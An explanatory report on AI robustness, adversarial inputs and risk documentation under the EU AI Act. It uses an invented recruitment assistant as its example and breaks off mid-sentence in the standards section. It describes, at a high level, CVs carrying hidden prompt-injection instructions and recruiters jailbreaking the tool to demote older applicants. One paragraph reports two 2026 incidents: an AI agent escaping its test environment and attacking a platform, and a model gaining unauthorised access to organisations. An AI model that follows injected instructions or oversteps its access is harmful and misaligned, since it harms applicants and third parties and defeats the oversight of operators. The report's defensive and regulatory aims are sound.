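# Robustness, resistance to adversarial inputs and documented risk assessment for deployed AI systems

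## What it means for an AI system to be robust

Robustness, in artificial intelligence, is the ability of a system to keep its behaviour acceptable when its inputs or operating conditions change in specified ways. Engineers care about it because a system that does well on test data can do badly in use, when the inputs look different, a component breaks or someone tries to make the system fail. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires companies that sell AI for sensitive uses such as hiring or credit scoring to reach an "appropriate level" of robustness, and European law requires organisations to document the safety and privacy risks of such systems. Meeting these duties takes tests and documents based on those tests. Both need a precise statement of what the system should withstand, because the word "robust" does not specify it.

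### The recruitment assistant

The running example is an invented recruitment assistant, and all figures for it are illustrative. A software company sells it to employers. An employer uploads a job description and the applications, each a CV and sometimes a covering letter. A document parser turns the files into plain text, and a language model, which the software company licenses from another developer, compares each application with the job description. The assistant gives every applicant a score from 0 to 100, with a sentence or two of reasons, and produces a ranked list. A recruiter uses the list to decide whom to interview.

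Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the software company is the provider, because it puts the system on the market under its own name. The employer is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority.

The European Commission's examples of high-risk AI systems, the class subject to the Act's strictest product requirements, include a tool nearly identical to the one in this example. It compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores, fit categories and a list of the top five candidates. Recruiters can overrule it, but the Commission still counts it as high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to their decision.

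### Robust in what respect, and against what

An employer learns almost nothing from a provider's brochure that calls the assistant robust, and the research literature does little to clarify the word. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost in Vagueness* that in computer vision alone, people use it for accuracy on unseen test images, performance on corrupted images and resistance to attack. Defining robustness as small changes in input causing only small changes in output leaves open which changes, which outputs and how small. *Lost in Vagueness* proposes splitting the term in two: robustness *of what*, meaning the measure of performance that must hold, and robustness *to what*, meaning the changes it must hold under.

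The right measure depends on which errors do the most harm. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) give the example of a video filter for children, which should maintain its precision (the share of videos it lets through that really are harmless) even if it blocks some good ones. A shop that wants to catch thieves may care more about recall, the share of actual shoplifters that the system flags, even if it raises false alarms. For the recruitment assistant, possible measures include the scores themselves, the order of applicants, and whether the best-qualified people reach the shortlist. A provider could choose a metric that flatters its model because, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck point out, the same model can look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another.

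Tamponi and colleagues compare two similar neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In both studies, researchers measured how well the model separated sick from healthy cases before and after a change. For the kidney-cancer model, the change was tampering, a plausible risk in digital pathology, so the researchers ran six kinds of attack at three strengths each. For the tuberculosis model, the change was geographic. The researchers trained it on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. A good result in either study would not show how well a model handles the change tested in the other.

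A robustness claim puts these choices on paper. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, define it as an explicit assertion with four parts, which for the recruitment assistant might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Recruitment assistant (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3.2 as sold, with its parser, prompts and language model |
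| Behaviour that must hold | Of two applicants for the same job, the clearly better qualified one ranks higher |
| Conditions | English and German CVs for office jobs, with changes of wording, length or layout that leave the facts alone |
| Level that counts as a pass | Correct order in at least 90% of test pairs, and a change of order in at most 5% of pairs after rewriting |

The last row is the acceptance criterion. It has two numbers because a stable ranking can still be useless. For example, an assistant that ranked people alphabetically by surname would never change its order after a rewrite.

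Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, ran almost exactly this kind of test. They took 17 occupations from a public database and invented six candidates for each, two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. They then produced every CV in five forms: the original bullet points, a padded version, paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and a version with the layout damage that file conversion causes. An automatic check removed 5 of the 510 versions because the rewriting had not preserved the facts. Six small language models scored each CV separately, and the researchers then compared the scores.

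The most accurate model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, scored the stronger candidate higher in 78.1% of pairs, but 29.6% of its pairwise decisions changed when only the presentation changed. Two keyword-matching programs changed only 4% and 5% of their decisions, but they scored the stronger candidate higher in fewer than half the pairs. The rewriting also left many of the keywords in place, which makes these programs look more robust than they are.

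The share of cases in which a weaker candidate overtook a stronger one is surely lower than 29.6%, because the researchers' formula counts a move from a tie to a narrow lead as a change, and some pairs consist of equally qualified candidates. The candidates were also synthetic and the models had between two and eight billion parameters, so a large commercial model might do much better. Still, the gap is big enough to show that a provider can't assess stability by measuring accuracy alone.

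### Four things that share a name

The claim in the table concerns ordinary change rather than attacks. Researchers call this problem distribution shift: the data a system receives in use differ from the data on which its developers built and tested it. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine, which changes the format of its images. In hiring, an employer might open its first warehouse vacancies after years of recruiting office staff, or a new CV template might become popular. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) associates such shifts with silent failures. This description fits the assistant well, because its ranked list would still arrive each morning with plausible scores.

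An adversarial input is one that somebody makes on purpose to cause a wrong or forbidden output. Hiring is unusually exposed to such inputs because, as *ResumeShield* (2026) stresses, applicants supply the material used to assess them. An applicant can put instructions to the model inside a CV. This is a case of prompt injection, in which a model follows a third party's instructions against the wishes of its user or operator. The same paper cites a study of about 200,000 real CVs from a commercial screening vendor, of which around 1% contained hidden instructions. That figure is second-hand and comes from one vendor's files, but if it is roughly right, an employer with 500 applicants should expect about five such CVs.

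Users may themselves try to misuse a system. A recruiter might ask the assistant to guess which applicants are over fifty and move them down the list. If the assistant's safeguards should block this request but the recruiter finds a phrasing that gets the help anyway, that phrasing is a jailbreak. The guesses may be accurate, so an accuracy test would not detect the failure. The tester has to measure whether the model helped at all. Misuse can also happen without ill will. The Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. One example would be an employer who runs the ranking on current staff to choose whom to make redundant.

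Resilience concerns what happens after something goes wrong. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) describes it as the ability to keep critical functions running with a bounded loss of performance, then to recover and adapt, even after failures that designers did not list in advance. A planned fallback is a large part of resilience. A white paper on defence systems, *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), recommends fallback behaviour that is specified beforehand, cautious by default, and returns control to the human operator as soon as conditions allow. The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page also accepts backup and fail-safe plans as a way to achieve robustness. In hiring, the fallback can be simple. When the parser cannot read a file, the assistant should set the application aside for a person to read instead of treating it as blank and scoring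 it zero. An assistant that did this reliably could be fairly resilient even with a bad parser.

Lawyers and engineers use "robustness" differently, which causes confusion. Nolte and colleagues interpret the Act's "robustness" as concerning unintentional causes and its "cybersecurity" as concerning deliberate ones, and they place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both kinds of cause.

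### The attacks that the AI Act names

For deliberate attacks, the article that the European Commission reproduces lists several classes against which providers of high-risk systems must take measures where appropriate.

- **Data poisoning** is the manipulation of training data. Somebody might slip fabricated hiring records into the data with which the provider tunes the assistant.
- **Model poisoning**, in the Act, is the manipulation of pre-trained components that a developer then uses in training. Nolte and colleagues describe it more broadly, as manipulation of the trained model.
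- **Adversarial examples**, which the Act also calls model evasion, are inputs designed to make the model err, such as a CV written to win an undeserved score.
- **Confidentiality attacks** aim to extract information about the training data or the model. Details of past applicants would be an obvious target.
- **Exploitation of model flaws** is the vaguest item, because the Act does not define "model flaws" and machine learning has no established counterpart. Nolte and colleagues would read the term as flaws that let an attacker exploit vulnerabilities specific to AI.

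The article does not mention prompt injection or jailbreaking by name. A CV with hidden instructions clearly falls within its category of inputs designed to make the model err. A recruiter who jailbreaks the system is harder to classify, because the article refers to unauthorised third parties and the recruiter is authorised to use the system.

### How far a test result reaches

Besides the language model, the assistant includes the parser, the prompts, the database, the code that turns scores into a list, and the screen on which the recruiter reads it. Nolte and colleagues read the Act as requiring an assessment of each component, from which the provider derives a result for the whole system. That seems necessary but probably not enough, because failures can also arise from interactions between components, as Owotogbe and colleagues note. For example, a parser might scramble the dates in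 two-column CVs, and a model that handles clean text well might then see gaps in a steady career. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* makes a similar argument about safety, that the tools, memory and retrieval around a well-behaved model can cause unsafe behaviour.

Chen and Xiao ran three of the models in their study twice, changing only the format of the prompt around the CV. With the chat format, Google's Gemma-2-2B preferred the stronger candidate in 57.6% of pairs, up from 28.7%, but its rate of changed decisions also rose, from 36.3% to 45.6%. A provider therefore cannot assume that the robustness figures published by a model's developer apply to its own system.

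Evidence that a system is robust under one condition also doesn't establish that it is robust under another. Owotogbe and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that stays accurate under a set amount of random noise but still needs separate tests for fog, blur and poor lighting. The same seems to be true of models that assess CVs. One model in Chen and Xiao's study, Qwen2.5-7B, changed 25.2% of its decisions when the text was padded and 47.2% when the layout was damaged, though Chen and Xiao offer this breakdown only as an illustration.

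The widest gap is between ordinary conditions and attack. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* warns that a certification argument based on best-case tests will not hold once an adversary is present, because an adversary can look for exactly the inputs that testers missed. Suppose that one in 1,000 harmless rewordings of a CV raises its score by mistake. A tester who samples rewordings at random will report an average error rate of about 0.1%. An attacker needs only one rewording that works and, even by guessing at random, has a chance of $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, of finding at least one in 1,000 independent tries.

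### Test results, risk assessments and audits

The Act, as published by the European Commission, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The assistant might misjudge 2% of covering letters, which recruiters reread anyway, and disclose a medical condition for one applicant in 50,000. The second risk is less probable but could easily deserve more attention because the harm is more severe.

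If the order changed in 38 of 1,000 test pairs, the rate is 3.8%, which is inside the 5% limit in the claim. The assessor still has to work out how those changes affect people, and the percentage alone is a poor guide. Nobody loses an interview when third and fourth place are swapped, but someone does when the swap is at the edge of the shortlist. The assessor therefore needs to know where employers draw that line, whether the swaps fall mostly on one group of applicants (perhaps those with foreign CV formats), how often recruiters catch them, and how serious it is to lose a chance at a job. The risk that remains after the provider and the employer have taken measures to reduce it is the residual risk.

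An audit, as Owotogbe and colleagues use the term, is a structured judgement on whether the available evidence supports the claim, within a stated scope and against stated criteria. An auditor could accept the 3.8% as correct and still reject the claim, for example because all 1,000 pairs were English CVs and the claim also covers German ones. What an auditor can check depends on their access. Some auditors can only query the system and look at its outputs, some can inspect the model's internals, and some also see code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor who could only query the recruitment assistant could repeat the rewriting test, but would struggle to find out whether the provider had tuned the product on the CVs used in that test.

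## What the law requires of providers and deployers

The EU AI Act puts most of the duties for a high-risk system such as the recruitment assistant on the company that sells it. None of the robustness duties apply yet, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 to delay them. The delay is the most important change in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July and which the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, now apply from 2 December 2027. Hiring tools would otherwise have had to comply from 2 August 2026. The rules for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates now apply from 2 August 2028.

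Under Article 111, a system already on the market when the rules would start applying to it generally comes under them only once its design changes significantly. An assistant that stayed at version 3.2 from November 2027 onwards might therefore remain outside the rules for years. A product that depends on a licensed language model seems unlikely to do so, because the model's developer will probably retire the model at some point, and replacing it looks like a significant change.

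### Managing the risk and documenting it

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the product is in use. The provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates them for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse. It then adopts measures in a set order of preference: designing the risk out, controlling what remains, and informing and training the deployer. If the assistant might infer age from graduation dates, removing those dates before the model reads the CV is a design measure, and comparing scores by age group each month is a control. A provider that only warns about age bias in the manual will struggle to show that it followed Article 9.

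Article 9 also requires providers to test the product before it goes on sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The Act lets the provider choose the figure, but the software company has to set its 5% limit on changes of order before it runs the test, and can't quietly raise the limit to 8% after a bad result.

Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 9 permits residual risk if it is "acceptable" and allows the provider to balance one requirement against another. They also conclude that the provider must regularly reconsider what level of robustness is appropriate, taking the state of the art into account. A level that was sufficient in 2027 could be too low in 2029, even if the product had not changed.

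Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, the cybersecurity measures, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. The provider must give accuracy figures both overall and for the specific groups on whom it intends the system to be used. If the assistant ranks 92% of test pairs correctly overall but only 79% of pairs with applicants educated abroad (both figures illustrative), the file should contain both numbers.

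Annex IV also requires the provider to record any trade-offs it makes. For example, it might make the ranking more stable by having the model ignore covering letters, and lose some accuracy as a result. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether robustness and accuracy conflict. They expect that standards may offer metrics and procedures for handling such trade-offs but won't prescribe how to balance the two.

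The provider of a hiring tool carries out the conformity assessment itself and declares that the system complies. Nobody outside the company has to check the documentation before launch, but the provider hands it over if an authority asks. An outsider may therefore read it for the first time only after something has gone wrong.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15 contains the robustness duty. In the final text, which the European Commission reproduces, paragraph 4 covers robustness and paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity. Papers based on the 2021 draft cite these as paragraphs 3 and 4, because legislators later added the current paragraph 2.

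Under the general duty in paragraph 1, the provider must design and develop the system so that it achieves an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and performs consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission, not providers, to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which would spare providers from inventing their own.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. It does not cover robustness, but Article 13 requires the instructions to include robustness, cybersecurity and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected levels. If the software company knows that the assistant's ranking becomes less stable with two-column CVs, an employer should therefore be able to read this in the instructions.

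Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. These may arise in the system, as when a parser scrambles dates, or in its environment, as when a recruiter uploads the wrong job description. The provider must take both technical and organisational measures.

The same paragraph also covers systems that keep learning after sale. Suppose the software company retrained the assistant every month on recruiters' decisions. Recruiters mostly interview people near the top of the list, so the assistant would learn from its own earlier rankings, and an early mistake about career breaks could become entrenched. The provider must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible.

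Feedback can also affect a system that never retrains. If applicants find out which phrases score well and copy them, CVs drift away from those the provider tested. Paragraph 4 does not mention this case, but Nolte and colleagues argue that a provider may still have to address it under paragraph 1, because such drift can reduce accuracy.

Paragraph 5 concerns unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. The provider must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attacks the paragraph lists, from data poisoning to confidentiality attacks. A filter that blocks suspicious CVs mainly prevents attacks, so the software company would also need some way to notice that a manipulated CV had got through and to correct the ranking.

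The paragraph refers to "AI specific vulnerabilities" without defining them. Nolte and colleagues propose imagining that a program with hand-written rules replaces the AI model, and asking whether the vulnerability would disappear. Hidden instructions in a CV exploit an AI-specific vulnerability, because a program that counts keywords would not follow them. A stolen recruiter password is not an AI-specific problem, because it would open the database whichever program scored the CVs.

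Nolte and colleagues infer that the robustness duty is stricter than the cybersecurity duty, because systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks. They suggest that this may be because providers have more control over errors than over attackers. That is only partly convincing, since the software company has little control over an employer that opens its first warehouse vacancies, but it can test for hidden instructions in CVs, which are a known problem.

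### How the legal terms map onto the technical ones

The Act distinguishes accidental from deliberate causes, roughly as machine-learning researchers distinguish non-adversarial from adversarial robustness. Nolte and colleagues offer this comparison as a simple heuristic, and it works reasonably well for planning tests. The software company could file its CV-rewriting results under paragraph 4 and its results on hidden instructions under paragraph 5.

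The match is only approximate. Cybersecurity in the AI Act also covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and attacks that overload a service, and no ranking test would detect either. An older law, the EU Cybersecurity Act, also includes accidents in its definition of a cyberthreat. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a certificate issued under that law can count as evidence of compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as it covers them. A provider could therefore hold a cybersecurity certificate that deals partly with accidental failures and still have to prove its system's robustness separately.

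### The terms that the Act leaves open

No provision gives a number for an "appropriate" level. Article 8 requires the provider to consider the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Nolte and colleagues take "appropriate" robustness to mean "as resilient as possible", which makes the duty sound stricter but still gives testers no threshold.

"Consistently" has no definition either. One candidate from the research literature is the variance of a performance metric over time. If $m_t$ is the share of test pairs that the assistant orders correctly in month $t$, and $\bar{m}$ is the average over $n$ months, the variance is

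$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(m_t - \bar{m})^2.$$

Two hypothetical versions of the assistant both average 90% over four months. One scores 91%, 90%, 89% and 90%, with a variance of 0.5 squared percentage points. The other scores 98%, 82%, 96% and 84%, with a variance of 50. The difference would matter to an employer that fills most of its jobs in a bad month. Low variance isn't enough, since an assistant that scored 40% every month would have a variance of zero. The formula also doesn't determine how much variation is too much, or whether to measure it by week or by year.

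In Article 15, "lifecycle" could mean the period when customers use the system, or everything from design to decommissioning. The Act uses "lifetime" elsewhere, and Nolte and colleagues can't establish whether the two words differ in meaning. They suggest that legislators may have chosen "lifecycle" so that providers would consider Article 15 during design rather than only just before launch. Under Article 2, the Act generally does not apply to testing and development before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

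There are good reasons to leave the required level open. Nobody can anticipate every attack, and providers cannot guarantee complete protection even against known ones, because attackers adapt to defences. The Act also covers products as different as exam graders and border-control systems, so a single limit on errors would be far too lax for some and unreachable for others. Any number that legislators had fixed in 2024 might already be out of date.

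The software company chooses the metric, the threshold and the test data, and then assesses itself. Two equally good assistants could therefore come with very different figures, making them hard for an employer to compare. Even an honest provider may not find out that its 5% limit was too generous until an authority disagrees. National authorities enforce these rules for most AI systems, so whether a limit is acceptable might vary from one country to another.

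On balance, there is a strong case for flexibility about the level but not about the method of measurement. The EU could let providers choose between 3% and 5% and still specify how to measure consistency, or require tests in every language in which a product is sold. Nolte and colleagues want harmonised standards and Commission guidelines to define the terms and explain how to evaluate systems, though they warn that standards can lag behind the technology. Draft European standards are supposed to provide part of this.

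### What the employer must do, and the fines

The employer's main duties are in Article 26. It must take technical and organisational measures to use the assistant according to the instructions, and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to overrule the assistant. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system, keep its logs, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. In many cases, data protection law requires a separate written assessment, and some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights.

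All of this depends on usable instructions. If the manual gives a robustness figure for English and German CVs, an employer that feeds in Polish ones is using the assistant outside the tested conditions and should know it. An employer can also become a provider under Article 25, and take on all of a provider's duties, by putting its own name on the assistant or substantially modifying it.

Breaches of the main provider and deployer duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. If the software company is a small firm with a turnover of €40 million, its maximum fine is €1.2 million. A group with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million. Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%, as Mondaq notes.

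### The language model underneath

The developer of the language model inside the assistant has separate duties, which already apply. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold, for example because of their number of users.

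Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. These risks are large-scale, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists cyberattacks, manipulation that harms people, loss of control over a model, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

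Nolte and colleagues found no explicit requirement that these models withstand distribution shift or noisy data, and they suspect that the complicated political negotiations over general-purpose models may explain the omission. The developer could therefore comply fully with Article 55 without ever checking whether its model treats a padded CV the same as a concise one, so the software company has to run that test itself.

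Nolte and colleagues also consider whether the "adequate" cybersecurity of Article 55 is a lower standard than the "appropriate" cybersecurity of Article 15. The English wording might suggest so, but the German text uses *angemessen* in both articles and the French uses *approprié* in both, which makes a deliberate difference less likely.

Developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, but signing it does not replace the Act or create the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. Developers that do not sign break no rule, but they must use other adequate means to show the Commission that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. X signed only the safety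 and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Developers that sign this chapter commit to writing a report on each model's systemic risks.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, with a transition until August 2027 for models already on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In extreme cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports, and it is building secure test environments to examine models itself.

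Staffing and budget may constrain the EU AI Office more than the limits of its legal power. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which judged the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first requests for information within weeks of gaining these powers, almost certainly on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent requests to more than 30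 companies. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

It is less clear whether the companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, and risks a fine only if it replies with incorrect or misleading information. But the August requests concerned models, and Mondaq says such requests fall under Article 91 and are legally binding. A model provider that ignores one can, according to Mondaq, be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Article 91 is the more specific rule, so the requests were probably binding in practice, although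 the word "simple" leaves some doubt.

Mondaq reports that the Commission sent two sets of requests. One asked about safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler likewise reports that only providers of models with systemic risk received the extra questions on Article 55. Many news reports, however, gave the impression that the Commission had questioned some 30 companies about safety.

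The hardest legal question so far is whether the EU AI Act applies to two incidents from the summer of 2026, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked the platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, states that the AI Office sent requests to both companies after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. Such requests are a preliminary step and do not establish that anyone broke the law. One possible reason for doubt is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If that exclusion covered internal tests of this kind, it would leave out a stage at which models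 have already caused harm.

### The rules in the United States

The main American state laws on advanced AI would apply to the developer of the language model but not to the company that sells the recruitment assistant. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, such as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

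SB 53 mainly holds companies to their own published commitments, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require any particular test or an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and it allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. By comparison, the European maximum of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in turnover. Illinois's SB 315, unlike SB 53, requires annual independent audits from 2028.

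The federal counterpart is a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). If the companies give the auditor enough access, the auditor could still find things that a self-assessment under the EU Act would miss.

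| Who | Main duties | From | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system, EU | Risk management, technical documentation, Article 15 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 inside regulated products | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Deployer of a high-risk system, EU | Follow instructions, oversee and monitor the system | Same dates | Same |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, EU | Evaluation with adversarial testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
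| Large frontier developer, California | Published risk framework and a report for each new model | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| Large frontier developer, New York | Published safety framework and incident reports | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Signatories of the White House accord | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | September 2026 | None |

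For the recruitment assistant itself, the most useful American document is probably the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It is voluntary, sets no thresholds, and organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation documents how far the system's results generalise beyond the conditions it was developed in, and evaluates its security and resilience. A provider that did this properly would already have much of the evidence that Annex IV requires.

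Colorado came closest to a European-style duty for hiring tools. Its 2024 AI law required employers and other deployers of high-risk systems to complete impact assessments at least once a year, covering the system's purpose, data, performance and risk of discrimination. The legislature postponed the start of this duty from February to 30 June 2026. Later amendments may have changed the duty or whether it is in force, so an employer in Colorado should check the current statute before preparing an assessment under the 2024 text.

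## How technical standards turn the duties into tests

The EU intends to fill the gaps in Article 15 with harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission cites in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. The Commission cited the first harmonised standard for the AI Act in October 2026, but it covers quality management. The standards on cybersecurity and robustness, which would set out how the software company should test its assistant, are unfinished, and work on the robustness standard has barely begun.

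### From request to presumption

The Commission starts the process by sending a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations whose members are national bodies such as Germany's DIN. It made its first request for the AI Act in May 2023, before the Act was law. According to the Commission, the requested standards cover ten areas, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Commission officials attend its meetings but don't take part in the drafting.

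Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that "shall" marks a requirement in these texts, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. If a robustness standard stated that providers "should" test their systems on documents with damaged layouts, the software company could skip that test and still follow the standard. An annex maps the requirements to the articles of the Act, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping.

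National bodies then open the draft for public comment, known as the enquiry stage, and normally vote on the final text. After publication, the Commission reviews the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it. From then on, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply, and an authority that doubts this has to disprove it. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so following the quality management standard would create no presumption about the assistant's rankings.

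A Council of the EU timeline shows that the deadline for the standards has moved from April 2025 to August 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the emergency measures of October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft with a positive enquiry could skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would address the comments in the next version. An organisation that spotted a serious gap during the enquiry might therefore have to wait until that version for a fix.

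### What a provider can do in the meantime

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider can always demonstrate compliance another way. Without a cited standard, it has to show directly that its system meets the Act's requirements. The software company would document its robustness claim, explain why 90% correct order and 5% changed order are suitable limits for a hiring tool, keep the test records, and expect to defend each choice if an authority asks.

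A provider can borrow methods from drafts and international standards, and probably should, because they are some evidence of the state of the art. But following them doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the Act, and some fit the Act badly. The European Commission warns that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, has different goals and definitions from the quality management system that the Act requires. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes more generally that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects the people affected. For example, rejecting a job applicant poses little risk to the employer's objectives, but the Act is meant to protect that applicant.

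### Where the cybersecurity and robustness standards stand

The cybersecurity standard is much further along. CEN-CENELEC's draft, *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282, 2026), went to public enquiry in May 2026. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German enquiry ran until 15 July. CEN and CENELEC still have to complete and publish the standard, and the Commission has to review it.

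Robustness originally shared a draft, prEN 18229-2, with accuracy. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia records a comment period on that project that closed on 6 January 2026. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, listed Part 2 as "Transparency" and had no part on robustness. Robustness then became a separate project, prEN 18229-5. Its page in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives a start date of 4 August 2026 and lists no draft.

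The Part 2 page in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* is still titled "Accuracy and robustness", but its abstract is about transparency. Most likely, JTC 21 reassigned the number and DIN kept the old title. Anyone who orders the German draft edition, dated January 2027, looking for robustness tests will probably receive a transparency standard.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, gives a rough idea of how long the remaining steps take. CEN and CENELEC announced its enquiry in October 2025 and published the standard in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect as a harmonised standard to 14 October 2026, about a year after the announcement. At that pace, the robustness standard would have to enter its enquiry by about December 2026 to be ready when the duties for hiring tools begin on 2 December 2027. That looks unlikely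 because the project started in August without a draft, so the software company should plan to prove robustness without the standard.

### The tests in the cybersecurity draft

The draft prEN 18282 supports paragraph 5 of Article 15 and covers only vulnerabilities specific to AI. According to its contents list, the provider first describes the circumstances in which the system operates, then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, selects measures, tests them and documents the result. The draft has separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each class of attack that the Act names.

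The definitions cover prompt injection, which the Act does not mention. Under the draft, a CV with hidden instructions is an "indirect prompt injection", because the instructions reach the model through a document. In a "direct prompt injection", the attacker enters the instructions into the system. This overlaps with jailbreaking. However, the draft defines cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties", so a recruiter who jailbreaks the assistant is as hard to classify under the draft as under the Act.

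Clause 11 contains the testing requirements. The free public sample of the draft includes the introduction, the scope and many of the definitions, but Clause 11 appears there only as headings, with no text beneath them. The full draft costs at least €149.80 from DIN. For the recruitment assistant, the clauses under the main headings would need to settle questions like these:

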